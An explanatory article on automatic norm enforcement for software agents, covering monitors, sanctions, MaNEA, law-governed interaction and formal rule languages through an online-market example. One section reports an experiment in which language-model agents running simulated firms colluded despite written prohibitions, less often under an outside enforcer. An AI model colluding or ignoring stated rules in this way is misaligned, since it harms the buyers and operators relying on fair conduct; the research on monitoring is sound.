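# Automatic norm enforcement for agents that do not reason about norms

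## What does it mean to enforce norms from outside the agents?

Automatic norm enforcement holds software agents to rules through a separate system, the enforcer. The enforcer monitors what the agents do, determines which rules they have kept or broken, and penalizes or rewards them accordingly. The subject belongs to the study of multi-agent systems, a branch of artificial intelligence, and draws on law, logic and economics. An agent does not need an internal representation of the rules, much as a newcomer to a city can learn from parking fines where not to park without reading the bylaws.

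An agent here is a program that selects its own actions. *Monitoring norms* (Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, 2018) describes agents as autonomous reasoning entities and includes the firms in a supply chain among them, but researchers also use the word for much simpler programs that only react to their surroundings. A multi-agent system is one in which several agents act and affect each other's results.

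An online market in which software agents buy and sell for their owners might have two rules for sellers. A seller that has received payment must ship the goods within three days, and it must not pass on the buyer's address while the order is open. If shipping costs the seller 30, a seller that takes the money and sends nothing is 30 better off than one that ships, unless it faces some consequence afterwards.

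Noriega, Chopra and colleagues use almost the same case in *Regulated MAS* (2013). They point out that in ordinary commerce nobody can stop a seller from failing to ship goods that the buyer has paid for, so buyers and sellers rely on a third party to step in. On a site such as eBay, the marketplace itself issues and enforces the rules. Buyers and sellers who found each other on Usenet, a discussion network older than the Web, also had rules but no ready way to enforce them.

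The market is an open system: agents built by different parties may join it, and the operator cannot inspect how they work. Arcos, Esteva and colleagues (2005) add that nobody knows the participants of such a system in advance, that they change over time, and that each acts to maximise its own utility. If the operator had programmed every seller, it could write the shipping rule into each one as a belief or a goal, which many agent designs store as explicit data. In an open market it has no such access, and Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum, in *Norms in Multiagent Systems* (2004), treat outside agents as black boxes for this reason. The operator can and should publish its rules, but it can neither keep a forbidden action out of an agent's intentions nor put a required one in. Criado, Argente and colleagues (2012), in *A Distributed Architecture for Enforcing Norms in Open MAS*, conclude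 that the platform on which the agents run has to implement the norms through its own control mechanisms.

So the enforcer can use only what is visible from outside the agents. The market's operator can see when a payment arrives, a message passes through its servers, or a carrier reports a parcel. Each time-stamped record of this kind is an event, and the sequence of events in one run of the system is a trace. The monitor is the part of the enforcer that receives events and checks for compliance, but it does not punish violations.

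### Norms, sanctions and rewards

"Norm" has so many meanings across the social sciences that the opening chapter of *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) does not settle on a single definition. In the narrow sense that matters for an enforcer, a norm is an explicit rule stating what agents in a given role must or must not do under stated conditions. The same chapter cites a template from the social sciences that fits this sense well: an individual of a certain kind, in a certain group, ought to perform a certain task in a certain situation. In the shipping rule, the individual is a seller, the group is the market, the task is shipping within three days, and the situation is having received payment. When the payment for order 17 comes in, the general rule produces a norm instance, which is this seller's duty to ship order 17 by a particular date.

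The shipping rule is an obligation and the address rule is a prohibition. Criado and colleagues assume that whatever no norm forbids is permitted, so a seller may choose its carrier or ship on the first day without any rule that allows it. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues instead write explicit permissions, such as one that lets an administrator enter a suspect's data in a police register. Such rules are useful where everything is forbidden by default, but a market does not need them.

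A sanction is a penalty the enforcer imposes after detecting a violation, and a reward is a benefit it gives after detecting compliance. Some human punishments don't carry over to software. In *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* ("where there is law, there is sanction", 2007), Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum see no useful electronic counterpart to prison, and they expect probation to fail because most agents would not register it as a warning. They think two kinds of sanction make sense. The institution can restrict what the agent can do next, through a ban or a fine that reduces its budget. It can also act in the agent's place on something the agent normally controls, such as paying a bill from a deposit the agent left on entry. In the market, the operator could refund the buyer of order 17 from the seller's deposit, which would both deter the seller and compensate the buyer.

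Noriega and colleagues argue that agents in commerce merely represent people, and that the people must bear the consequences. They compare this to a business owner who has an accountant prepare a government filing. The owner remains answerable for the filing unless the accountant has broken the rules of accountancy. A sanction such as a fine can therefore have an effect even when a seller program cannot change its own behaviour, because its owner may notice the losses and replace it.

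A system can enforce a norm by making violations impossible, which the literature calls regimentation, or by punishing them. Noriega and colleagues credit Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot with bringing this distinction into the field. Grossi and colleagues explain it through chess. If a chess program refuses illegal moves, its players have to follow the rules. If a referee instead penalises every illegal move, the rules stay the same but the game changes, because a player can make an illegal move on purpose to distract the opponent and accept the penalty. They add that a rule agents cannot break is, to those agents, just a fact about their world.

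Prohibitions are much easier to enforce by blocking than obligations are. The chapter in Andrighetto and colleagues' volume gives the example of a railway platform with a gate that opens only for a valid ticket. No comparable gate can make an autonomous agent do something, so the designer has to use incentives for most obligations. The market's two rules roughly follow this distinction. The operator cannot pack the parcel itself, but it can filter buyers' addresses out of messages on its own servers, though not out of a private channel between two sellers.

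### Agents with and without a notion of norms

A norm-aware agent represents norms and considers them when deciding what to do. According to *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, a 2026 evaluation, such an agent should identify the relevant norms, detect compliance and violations, and decide whether to follow a norm after considering the consequences. A norm-unaware agent has no representation of norms, so they affect it only through what happens to it.

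Grossi and colleagues sort agents by an older scale of autonomy with four levels. Agents at the lowest level only react to cues. Those at the second level choose their own plans, those at the third also choose among goals, and those at the top judge goals by the norms of the system. Agents below the top level lack the concept of a sanction. A seller without that concept treats a fine for late shipping as one more effect of shipping late, like a higher postage rate. The fine may still give the seller a good reason to ship on time, if the seller can connect it to shipping late.

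Grossi and colleagues are rather pessimistic about whether norm-aware agents will obey norms. An agent that understands sanctions can work out the fine in advance and decide that the violation is worth it. The institution can use milder penalties only if the agent's programmer has also given it a preference for compliance. The operator of an open market cannot check for that preference and will usually have sellers of both kinds. Criado and colleagues therefore require a platform to serve both. Such a platform applies sanctions to everyone and publishes information about violations, which norm-aware agents can use to avoid partners that cheat.

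### Who does the enforcing

Dastani and colleagues match three parties that can hold an agent to a norm with three kinds of norm. A central institution issues and enforces legal norms, the community of agents upholds its social norms through reputation and stigma, and the individual agent monitors its own moral norms.

If other agents enforced the norms, the market's buyers would have to punish a seller that did not ship, by refusing further business or warning others. This needs no central machinery, but Criado and colleagues object that the agents' programmers must then build in the ability to detect violations and take part in disputes. Dastani and colleagues also note that an agent monitoring others has its own goals, which may conflict with honest monitoring. A buyer would also have difficulty discovering that a seller had passed on an address.

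An agent that enforces norms on itself must understand the norms and be willing to follow them, which the operator of an open system cannot verify. A central institution requires neither, but it must be able to observe events and have some leverage over the agents, such as a deposit or the power to exclude them. These approaches can also be combined, for instance by letting buyers report violations for the institution to check.

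Central enforcement raises the question of who enforces the rules on the enforcer. Grossi and colleagues observe that enforcing a norm means adding more norms. In their organ transplant example, one rule forbids using racial data to allocate organs, another requires an inspecting authority to make random checks, and a third requires a fine when the checks find a violation. The inspectors could break their rules too, so they would need enforcers of their own, and so on. Human institutions stop at some final court. Grossi and colleagues argue that one level should be enough in an electronic institution, because the designer programs the enforcing agents and can count on them to follow their rules. They concede in a footnote that this would no longer hold if institutions began to hire outside agents as enforcers.

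### Where the idea comes from

Early work on rules for artificial agents had no enforcer. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) asked how robots with different programmers could share a space without colliding, and without a master program or endless negotiation. They proposed social laws that designers fix in advance, such as keeping to the right of the path. One of their laws sends every robot along a single winding route through all the points of a square grid. It provably prevents collisions, but on a 100 by 100 grid a robot might travel nearly 10,000 steps to reach the point just behind it. A more flexible law, for robots that can sense their neighbours, also prevents collisions and allows much more direct routes, but both guarantees hold only if every programmer obeys the law.

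Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, addressed that weakness. When agents have different designers, some laws may be irrational to follow. He therefore looked for stable laws, under which no agent can improve its worst-case result by deviating while the other agent conforms, and showed that in some situations none exists. The market's shipping rule is unstable in a single sale with no consequences for a breach, because the seller saves 30 by breaking it. An enforcer can make the rule stable by changing what a breach costs the seller.

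A second line of work came from deontic logic, the formal study of obligation, permission and prohibition. In an *Introduction* to the field, McNamara and Prakken trace the discipline to a 1951 paper by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. According to a *Review of deontic logic in computer science*, computer scientists took it up in earnest around 1991, when the first workshop on deontic logic in computer science met in Amsterdam. In *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum saw its main use as describing ideal constraints that a system may in fact violate. An enforcer needs to be able to express that a seller ought to have shipped and did not, which an ordinary specification cannot do.

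Electronic institutions then turned rules into running software. Designers specified roles and permitted conversations in a language called ISLANDER, and the AMELI platform ran the specification. The standard example was an electronic fish auction, the Fishmarket. In AMELI, every outside agent communicated through a "governor", a program that dropped any message the rules did not allow, so enforcement mostly meant blocking. Governors also kept a list of each agent's outstanding obligations, such as paying for a lot it had won, but Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues complained in 2004 that ISLANDER offered no way to specify a sanction. Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues likewise found in *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions* (2007) that existing systems relied mostly on constraints, which severely limited the agents' autonomy.

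Researchers responded to this in the mid-2000s by turning their attention to sanctions, and *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* is the clearest statement of that approach. Later platforms, such as the MaNEA architecture of Criado Pacheco, Argente Villaplana and colleagues (2013), detect violations and punish them automatically. One difficulty that Grossi and colleagues raised remained open. Designing a sanction that works requires assumptions about how the agents work inside, and no such assumption is safe when the agents come from many developers.

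### Language-model agents

Agents built on large language models have made that difficulty much more pressing. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) describes a "modern revival" of the institutional approach for such agents. Part of the reason is that companies now deploy agents that negotiate and trade with other companies' agents, as in the open systems of the older literature. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that research on normative multi-agent systems presupposed a cognitive mechanism designed by the experimenter. With language models, as with animals, the researcher may not know what mechanism is at work. This is a problem for designs that depend on a known norm-reasoning component. It affects an enforcer that judges only events much less, although the size and form of its sanctions still depend on guesses about how agents will respond.

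Language models seem to offer a shortcut, because an operator can state a rule to them in plain English. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts the older monitors and fines with language-model agents that correct themselves by reasoning about their guiding principles. This may not be enough when agents gain by breaking the rule. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put language-model agents in charge of firms in a simulated market, where the firms could gain by dividing the products between them instead of competing. Severe collusion appeared in 50% of runs without governance and in 5.6% of runs with an outside enforcer that imposed consequences when there was evidence of collusion. Prohibiting collusion in the agents' instructions, without enforcement, brought no reliable improvement.

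The experiment shows that an agent can be given a rule and still not follow it, but it covers only one kind of market and one kind of offence, so it cannot show that written rules never work. The accompanying framework paper, also titled *Institutional AI* (2026), presents ISLANDER and AMELI as forerunners. It credits AMELI with applying sanctions, which is more than Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues found in the specification language behind it. Even so, Institutional AI resembles these earlier systems in keeping the rules in a public specification outside the agents and having a separate program carry them out.

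## How does an enforcer turn events into sanctions and rewards?

MaNEA, the Magentix2 Norm-Enforcing Architecture, is an enforcer for open systems with both norm-aware and norm-unaware agents. It runs on Magentix2, a platform that carries the agents' messages and keeps a register of roles and norms. Criado and colleagues described the design in a workshop paper that reports no experiment. In her doctoral thesis, *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Criado Pacheco refined the algorithms and compared them with two rival designs. She and colleagues also published a journal article in 2013.

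### Events and who receives them

An event in MaNEA has four fields: a type, a time, an origin (the agent or component that generated it) and any other data needed to interpret it. When seller A ships order 17, the event could be written as "shipped, time 52, seller A, order 17". The platform's own code generates general events, for example when an agent takes on a role. Agents can generate events specific to one application, such as "shipped", but these are weaker evidence because a seller could publish a "shipped" event and keep the goods.

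The enforcer reads only part of the trace. A component that needs certain events sends a template to the platform's Trace Manager, which forwards only the events that match. A template has a type, an origin and data, but the origin may be left open and the data may contain variables. For example, the template "paid, from anyone, order N" matches every payment in the market, and a payment for order 17 sets N to 17. Programmers call this publish-and-subscribe. The usual alternative is overhearing, in which the monitor receives a copy of every message and picks out the relevant ones itself. Subscribing should require fewer messages as long as most of the agents' actions are irrelevant to the norms.

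### A norm in eight fields

Criado and colleagues write a norm as a tuple, a fixed sequence of fields. For order 17, the market's two rules would look like this:

| Field | Shipping norm | Address norm |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | ship-17 | address-17 |
| Modality | obligation | prohibition |
| Target role | seller of order 17 | seller of order 17 |
| Activation | order 17 paid | order 17 opened |
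| Expiry | three days up for order 17 | order 17 closed |
| Regulated condition | order 17 shipped | buyer's address passed on |
| Sanction | fine | fine |
| Reward | small credit | small credit |

The activation, the expiry and the regulated condition are all event templates, so the enforcer has no clock for deadlines. The three days end only when another component, such as a timer in the market's software, publishes an event marking their end.

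MaNEA applies each instance of a norm to every agent in the norm's target role, and it cannot fill in a variable for the role as it does for the order number. This suits Criado Pacheco's own example, in which all the robots on an assembly line must report their performance during an audit. But if the shipping norm's target role were simply "seller", a payment for order 17 would oblige every seller in the market to ship order 17, and the enforcer would fine all those that did not. The operator can avoid this by creating a role for each order and registering the norms for it when the order opens, since MaNEA accepts new norms while the system is running.

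The last two fields hold actions, which depend on the application. Criado Pacheco mentions lowering a seller's public rating, as eBay does, or expelling the agent. She also allows for other agents to carry out the sanction. Either field can be empty. MaNEA leaves it to the operator to decide how large a fine has to be.

### From payment to fine

The enforcer does this in two layers. The upper one, the Norm Manager, keeps a list of registered norms and a list of live instances. When the operator registers the shipping norm, the Norm Manager subscribes to its activation event. When the payment arrives, the Norm Manager fills in any variables, adds the instance to its list, announces the new instance in an event and subscribes to the expiry event. If the same payment event arrives twice, the instance is already on the list, so no second duty is created. The Norm Manager does not check at any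 point whether anyone has shipped. At expiry it deletes the instance and announces the deletion in another event.

The lower layer, the Norm Enforcer, turns events into sanctions and rewards. It keeps a list of which agents hold which roles. When it receives the announcement of a new instance, it opens a separate record for each agent in the target role. Criado and colleagues call this record a "power". It contains a flag, initially set to "no", for whether the regulated event has occurred. The Norm Enforcer then subscribes to the regulated event with the agent's name in the origin field.

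When an event fulfils an obligation, the Norm Enforcer rewards the agent and deletes the record. When an event breaches a prohibition, it sanctions the agent and sets the record's flag to "yes", but keeps the record open so that it can sanction further breaches. When the instance expires, the Norm Enforcer checks the remaining records, sanctioning the agent for any obligation whose flag is still "no" and rewarding it for any prohibition whose flag is still "no". It also publishes every sanction and reward as an event.

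The table follows order 17 through four possible histories. The first two concern the shipping norm and the other two the address norm.

| History | Event | Norm Manager | Norm Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid, shipped in time | paid | creates the instance | opens a record for the seller, flag "no" |
| | shipped | | rewards the seller, deletes the record |
| | three days up | ends the instance | has no record left, does nothing |
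| Paid, not shipped by expiry | paid | creates the instance | opens a record, flag "no" |
| | three days up | ends the instance | flag still "no": sanctions the seller, deletes the record |
| Address passed on twice | order opened | creates the instance | opens a record, flag "no" |
| | address passed on | | sanctions the seller, sets the flag to "yes" |
| | address passed on | | sanctions the seller again |
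| | order closed | ends the instance | flag "yes": gives no reward, deletes the record |
| Order closed with no leak | order opened | creates the instance | opens a record, flag "no" |
| | order closed | ends the instance | flag still "no": rewards the seller, deletes the record |

A seller that ships on the fourth day pays the same fine as one that never ships, because the enforcer has already deleted the record. After that, the norm gives the seller no reason to send the goods. The operator could add another norm, triggered by the sanction event, that obliges the seller to ship or refund within a week.

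The monitor matches events to templates literally, so a near match does not count. In the assembly-line example, two robots must report their performance on a task before the audit ends. One reports a performance of 0.45 and receives a reward. The other reports a cost of 0.5 for the same task. That report does not fit the template, so the Norm Enforcer never receives it and sanctions the robot when the audit ends.

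The origin field can cause a similar failure in the market. The Norm Enforcer subscribes to "shipped" events from the seller, so a carrier's scan of the parcel, published under the carrier's name, would not count. The scan is better evidence than the seller's report, but to use it the operator would need a component that republishes it under the seller's name. The templates also have no field for time. The Norm Enforcer handles events in order of arrival, so if a "shipped" event waits in a queue until after the expiry, the seller pays a fine even though the time stamp shows that it shipped within three days.

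### Leaving a role, expulsion and repeal

When an agent voluntarily leaves a role, MaNEA immediately sanctions it for every obligation it has not yet fulfilled, even if the deadline is still a day away. Without this rule, a seller could take the payment for order 17, give up the role on the second day and owe nothing.

An agent that the platform expels from a role also loses its records, but it is not sanctioned. Criado and colleagues treat expulsion as a disciplinary measure in itself. This makes sense for a single order, since the seller may be unable to ship after expulsion. It works less well for a seller with twenty paid orders outstanding, which faces twenty fines if it leaves but none if the operator expels it. Before expelling such a seller, the operator would have to settle those orders, for instance from the seller's deposit.

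Leaving a role also ends its prohibitions, and MaNEA has no safeguard against agents leaving to avoid them. The Norm Enforcer deletes the record and stops watching for the forbidden event, without applying a sanction or reward. A seller could therefore ship order 17, give up the role and pass on the buyer's address while the order is still open. To prevent this, the market would have to keep sellers in the role until the order closes.

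An agent that joins a role takes on the role's live instances, with their deadlines unchanged. If a second seller took over order 17 on the third day, it would have to ship the order that day.

The operator can also delete a norm. The Norm Manager then removes every instance of it and announces the deletion, and the Norm Enforcer drops the records without imposing a sanction or giving a reward. For example, it does not fine a seller that was an hour away from a fine or reward one that has protected an address for weeks. The algorithms do not refund fines that the enforcer has already collected.

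### What silence counts as

At expiry, the Norm Enforcer treats the obligation as broken if no "shipped" event has arrived, and the prohibition as kept if no leak event has arrived. It has no separate verdict for cases where evidence is missing.

This is a reasonable default if the monitor receives every relevant event, and the only practical one for a prohibition, since no single event could prove that a seller never passed on an address. But missing events cause opposite errors for the two kinds of norm. If a "shipped" event is lost, the enforcer fines a seller that met its obligation. A seller that leaks an address through a private channel goes unpunished and also collects the reward for good conduct when the order closes. The operator could leave the reward field of the address norm empty, but then careful sellers would get no reward either.

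The default also affects what agents have reason to report. A seller gains by ensuring that its shipment produces an event, so sellers are likely to supply some of the evidence needed to monitor obligations. But a seller that breaches the address rule has good reason to keep the breach out of the trace. For prohibitions, the operator therefore has to rely on events that the platform generates itself or on reports from other agents.

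Criado Pacheco writes that most work on norm enforcement assumes a shared reality that the institution can observe completely, which is too strong an assumption for uncertain environments. She proposes that later enforcers should themselves be agents that weigh partial evidence and settle disputes about what happened. MaNEA has no such procedure, so a seller cannot contest a fine even with a receipt from its carrier.

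### What the tests measured

Criado Pacheco tested how many messages MaNEA needs compared with two other designs. In the one proposed by Cardoso and Oliveira, a central monitor receives a report of every action. In the two-layer design by Modgil and colleagues, observers receive every report and pass on only those that matter for a norm.

For the central monitor, the number of messages is

agents × rounds + F + V,

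where each agent performs one action per round, F is the number of times agents fulfil norms and V the number of violations. For MaNEA, each norm costs

1 + (3 + r) × A + 3E + 3F + 2V,

where r is the number of agents in the target role, A the number of activations and E the number of expiries. The first formula grows with everything the agents do. The second grows only with events that concern a norm, but each of those costs several messages, because the components have to subscribe, unsubscribe and inform each other.

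MaNEA's formula gives 1 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 11 messages for the shipping norm on order 17, if the role has one seller and that seller ships on time. The central monitor needs one message for each action plus one for the reward, so MaNEA uses fewer messages once the agents perform more than ten actions per order, including the searching and haggling that no norm regulates. If the role had 100 sellers, the activation alone would take 103 messages.

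The simulation had 100 agents, 10 roles and 20 norms. In each of 100 rounds, every agent picked one action at random from 1,000 (100 types with 10 variants each). Each norm has an activation, an expiry and a regulated condition, so 60 of the 100 types were relevant to a norm. The central monitor received 10,000 reports, not counting the sanctions and rewards it sent. MaNEA needed fewer messages than either alternative in this simulation, and the difference grew with the number of rounds.

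Criado Pacheco then varied one quantity at a time and found that MaNEA did not always keep its advantage. Overhearing did better when there were fewer than 60 types of action, all of them regulated. MaNEA also did worse when each type had fewer than about seven variants, because random actions then matched active norm instances more often. With very few roles, it did no better than the design by Modgil and colleagues, since each norm then applied to many agents. She concludes that MaNEA does worse in an over-regulated system, where it might be better to block forbidden actions outright.

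MaNEA stayed ahead at every number of agents up to 500, but Criado Pacheco increased the number of variants in step with the number of agents. The formula multiplies the number of agents in a role by the number of activations, and both could rise together in a growing market. MaNEA's traffic might then grow faster than the market, unless the operator keeps roles small, for example by creating one for each order.

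These tests measured only communication. The simulated agents acted at random and could not respond to a sanction, so the results do not show whether enforcement by MaNEA changes behaviour. The tests also did not measure how long a verdict takes or how often it is wrong. The communication comparison depends on how often norms apply, and Criado Pacheco knew of no study that had measured this in a real system.

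### A controller beside every agent

MaNEA keeps its norms and records in components that many agents share. In *Law-Governed Interaction*, Minsky and Ungureanu instead placed a separate program, called a controller, between each agent and the network. All controllers in a group have the same rules, called the law. When an agent sends a message, or one arrives for it, its controller applies the law to that event and to a small store of facts about the agent, which the agent cannot change. The controller may then forward, alter or drop the message, or update the store.

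Minsky and Ungureanu's main example protects a shared database from overuse. Each query uses one unit of the sender's budget, and the controller forwards a query only if the budget is positive. In an extended version, an agent that has sent no query for ten seconds loses its unused budget. This version uses what they call an enforced obligation. The law imposes an obligation with a deadline, and the agent cancels it by taking the required action. If the deadline passes first, the controller carries out the sanction.

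The market's shipping rule fits this scheme well. When the buyer's payment message reaches the seller's controller, the law imposes an obligation that comes due in 259,200 seconds (three days). A shipping notice from the seller cancels it. Otherwise the controller takes the fine from a deposit in its store. The obligation must include the order number because cancelling removes all pending obligations of the same type. Without the number, one shipment would cancel the seller's obligations to every buyer. Unlike MaNEA, the controller has its own clock. It can also prevent a breach by dropping a message that contains the buyer's address.

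Giving each agent its own controller spreads the load almost perfectly when a rule concerns only one agent. Minsky and Ungureanu calculate that a central coordinator that takes two milliseconds to handle each message becomes congested above 500 messages a second, and a single busy agent can then slow the whole group. With separate controllers, capacity grows in proportion to the number of agents, and a busy agent mostly delays itself.

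By one estimate, regulating a message sent over a long-distance network adds about 2% to the time it would take unregulated if each controller runs on its agent's own machine, and about 100% if a central coordinator does the regulating. The 2% figure assumes that a controller needs one millisecond to apply the law. The actual software needed 3.5 milliseconds, which would raise the figure to about 7%. In a test on a late-1990s workstation, one controller handled between 290 and 390 events a second while serving one to ten agents.

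The low-overhead arrangement is insecure because the owner of a machine can tamper with a controller that runs on it. Where this is a danger, Minsky and Ungureanu recommend that a trusted authority run the controllers, with digital signatures on the messages between them. Each message then passes through two remote controllers, which raises the added time to about 200%, twice that of the central coordinator. An open market, where sellers gain from cheating, would probably have to accept this delay or let groups of agents share a trusted controller.

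Law-governed interaction regulates only the messages that agents choose to send under the law, so two sellers can still exchange addresses by other means. But a market can pressure agents to adopt the law by accepting orders only from those that do. Minsky (2014), in *Bracing Heterogeneous Distribted Systems via Built-in Frameworks*, later proposed a similar framework around an entire distributed system, which also controls the flow of messages without relying on knowledge of the components' code.

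Rules that involve several agents are harder for this design. Criado and colleagues object that it cannot place a duty on one agent because of a message that another agent sent independently. If the buyer of order 17 pays a bank instead of the seller, the seller's controller receives nothing and imposes no obligation. Minsky and Ungureanu partly answer this by showing that their scheme can enforce any policy a central coordinator can, if the law redirects the relevant messages to one agent that acts as the coordinator. In this case, it would be enough for the bank to notify the seller's controller. The scheme can therefore enforce such rules, but a rule that depends on many agents brings back the central bottleneck that the controllers were meant to remove.

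### Carrying duties from one activity to another

The governors in AMELI, a platform for electronic institutions, resemble these controllers. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) divides an institution into activities called scenes, such as an auction or a payment, each with a protocol that specifies who may send which messages at each stage. An agent gives its message to its governor, which passes it to the scene manager. If the message fits the protocol, the scene manager forwards it to the recipients' governors. If not, the agent learns that its action has failed. In the paper's example, the scene manager rejects a buyer's bid for zero units at 18 euros in an auction.

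AMELI spreads its load across one governor for each agent, one manager for each running scene, one manager for each passage between scenes, and one manager for the whole institution. The managers can run on different machines.

For obligations, a governor splits each norm into two rules. One adds the obligation when certain messages have occurred, and the other removes it once the agent has sent the required message. AMELI records the agent, message and scene of a pending obligation, but no deadline or sanction. In order 17, the seller's governor could therefore list an unshipped order as pending for years without registering a breach. The governor also works only from messages that its own agent has sent or received, so the payment to the bank poses the same difficulty for it as for a controller.

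In *A Distributed Architecture for Norm Management in Multi-Agent Systems*, García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and Vasconcelos extended AMELI with normative managers, which hold rules that connect one scene to another. When a client accepts an offer in the negotiation scene, for example, a normative manager creates an obligation to pay in the payment scene. When the client pays, another rule creates an obligation in the work scene for a worker who took no part in the negotiation or the payment. The work scene's manager informs the governors of the agents concerned, including agents that join later in the same role.

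Designers can use one normative manager for all the rules that link activities or a separate one for each rule. As in MaNEA, a normative manager subscribes only to the changes its rules depend on. The load on normative managers therefore grows with the number of connections between activities, while governors and scene managers handle everything local.

Unlike MaNEA's algorithms, this design also checks for conflicts between norms. Norms from different activities may make the same action both obligatory and forbidden for an agent. García-Camino and colleagues note that ruling out all such conflicts in advance is computationally intractable. Their scene managers therefore check each new norm and, if it conflicts with existing ones, either ignore it or remove those norms. Scene managers do the checking because a governor holds only its own agent's norms and could not resolve a conflict that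 affects everyone in a role.

The check by García-Camino and colleagues would miss the conflict between the market's two rules. To ship order 17, the seller has to give the buyer's address to a carrier, which the address norm forbids. The check would not catch this because shipping and passing on an address are different actions, even though the first requires the second. MaNEA would not catch it either, and would fine the seller for passing on the address and then reward it for the shipment. The operator has to write the exception for carriers into the norm.

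*Distributed norm management for multi-agent systems* (Vasconcelos, García-Camino and colleagues, 2011) makes the approach more precise. Its norms have deadlines, and an obligation is breached if no matching message has a time stamp at or before the deadline. A shipping notice that reaches the monitor late but has a time stamp that meets the deadline would therefore still count, which it would not in MaNEA.

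The system that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe records norms and resolves conflicts between them, but does not punish violations. Agents can violate any norm that the system does not make impossible to break, and they assume no further means of enforcement. They consider only messages, so a physical act such as a delivery enters the system as a report, which they assume is truthful. That assumption is the most likely to fail in a market where a seller gains 30 by claiming to have shipped.

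## How must a rule be written so that a machine can tell whether it was kept?

A person understands "ship within three days of payment" without further explanation, but a monitor needs to know which events count as payment and shipping, who reports them, and when the three days end. Modgil, Oren and colleagues show in *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms* that a careless choice invites cheating. If only the supplier can confirm that money has arrived, it can withhold confirmation and let the buyer be sanctioned. If the buyer's own message is enough to confirm payment, the buyer can send it without paying. They therefore require the agents to agree in advance on what counts as keeping or breaking a norm, and on whom they trust to report it. In the market, buyers and sellers might agree that a parcel has shipped when the carrier first scans it.

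Once the parties have settled this, they can write the rule in several formal languages, which differ mostly in how they handle time.

### A duty as a network of states

Modgil and colleagues give a norm much the same parts as MaNEA does, but let its conditions refer to a clock. The shipping norm would look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Activation | payment for order N arrives at time T |
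| Condition | order N has shipped, or it is no later than T + 3 days |
| Expiry | order N has shipped, or it is later than T + 3 days |
| Target | seller of order N |

A program translates the norm into a network of five states: abstract, activated, violated, not violated and expired. Each arrow between states is labelled with a fact and the name of the observer the agents trust to report it. The observer doesn't have to be the seller, so the carrier's scan can be used directly as evidence, which was not possible in MaNEA.

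When the payment for order 17 arrives, the monitor makes a copy of the network, fills in the order number and the time, and moves the copy to "activated". The three days have not passed, so the condition holds and the copy moves to "not violated". If the carrier reports a shipment on the second day, the copy moves to "expired". Because the copy came from "not violated", the monitor reports that the seller fulfilled its duty.

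If the three days pass without a shipment, two arrows out of "not violated" become available at the same time, one to "violated" and one directly to "expired". The monitor has to try the arrow to "violated" first. Otherwise it would report that a seller that never shipped had fulfilled its duty.

Modgil and colleagues discuss a buyer's duty to pay a supplier that may go bankrupt. If the norm covers bankruptcy only in its activation condition, the duty stays in force when the supplier goes bankrupt a day after activation, so the exception belongs in the expiry condition. The same applies when a buyer in the market cancels order 17 after paying.

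The address norm becomes an obligation not to pass the address on, and if someone leaks the address, the norm's copy moves to the "violated" state. Some obligations can be met again after a violation. For example, a driver who must keep to the left breaks the norm by drifting right and complies again by moving back. The network tracks each change until the journey ends.

Modgil and colleagues tested a prototype on a simulated aircraft maintenance contract, in which a service site had seven days to repair an engine. The monitor correctly reported a timely repair, a missed deadline and a forbidden order for parts. The test shows that the design runs, but not how it handles dishonest reports. The prototype accepted the site's own message as proof of repair, which Modgil and colleagues call "unwise". The monitor can give the label of the last arrow as its reason, such as "three days passed and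 no shipment". This label identifies the breach but not its cause, which might be a strike at the carrier.

### What starts a duty and what ends it

The event calculus is a logic for working out what is true at a given time from a record of events. Farrell, Sergot and colleagues, in *Using the Event Calculus for Tracking the Normative State of Contracts*, applied it to agreements such as a contract for an email service. Their central axiom is that a fact holds at time T if some event started it at or before T and no event has ended it since. A duty is one such fact. For the shipping norm, the operator would write:

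- The event "order N paid" starts the duty to ship order N, along with a three-day timer.
- The event "order N shipped" ends the duty.
- If the timer runs out first, the timeout starts the operator's power to fine the seller.

Suppose the buyer pays on day 0 and the seller ships on day 5. The duty to ship holds on day 1 and still holds on day 4, after the timeout on day 3, because no event has ended it. A late seller still owes the goods, whereas MaNEA deletes its record at the deadline. *Modeling Obligations with Event-Calculus* (Hashmi, Governatori and Wynn) calls an obligation that survives its own violation "perdurant". The operator can also query the past, for instance to settle a dispute about whether the seller owed the goods at noon on day 2.

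The language can also keep running totals. In the email contract, the provider owes a fixed sum for each full period of a set number of minutes that the service is down. The market could similarly charge a seller for each day of delay, which would give the seller a reason to ship late rather than never.

Small errors in encoding a rule can change who owes what. In Farrell and colleagues' system, as in Minsky and Ungureanu's, delivering one parcel could end a seller's duties to all its buyers unless the delivery event identifies which duty it ends. Hashmi and colleagues point out that in the standard event calculus, an event that starts a fact already in force changes nothing, so if the operator left the order number out of the duty, a second buyer's payment would create no second duty. Hashmi and colleagues also object that a duty begins only in the instant after its trigger, although some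 duties apply immediately, such as removing shoes on entering a mosque. Their extension gives each trigger an explicit delay, which may be zero.

### Kept, broken or undecided

A monitor usually has to judge a run that is still going on. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, address this with linear temporal logic, which describes infinite sequences of states using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". They define three verdicts on the finite trace seen so far:

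- The rule is kept if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies it.
- The rule is broken if no possible continuation satisfies it.
- Otherwise the verdict is undecided.

If the monitor starts when the payment for order 17 arrives, the shipping duty is "(not expired) until shipped", where "expired" is the event that marks the end of the three days. The rule is kept if the shipment comes first, whatever happens later, and broken if the deadline comes first. The verdict is undecided until one of them happens.

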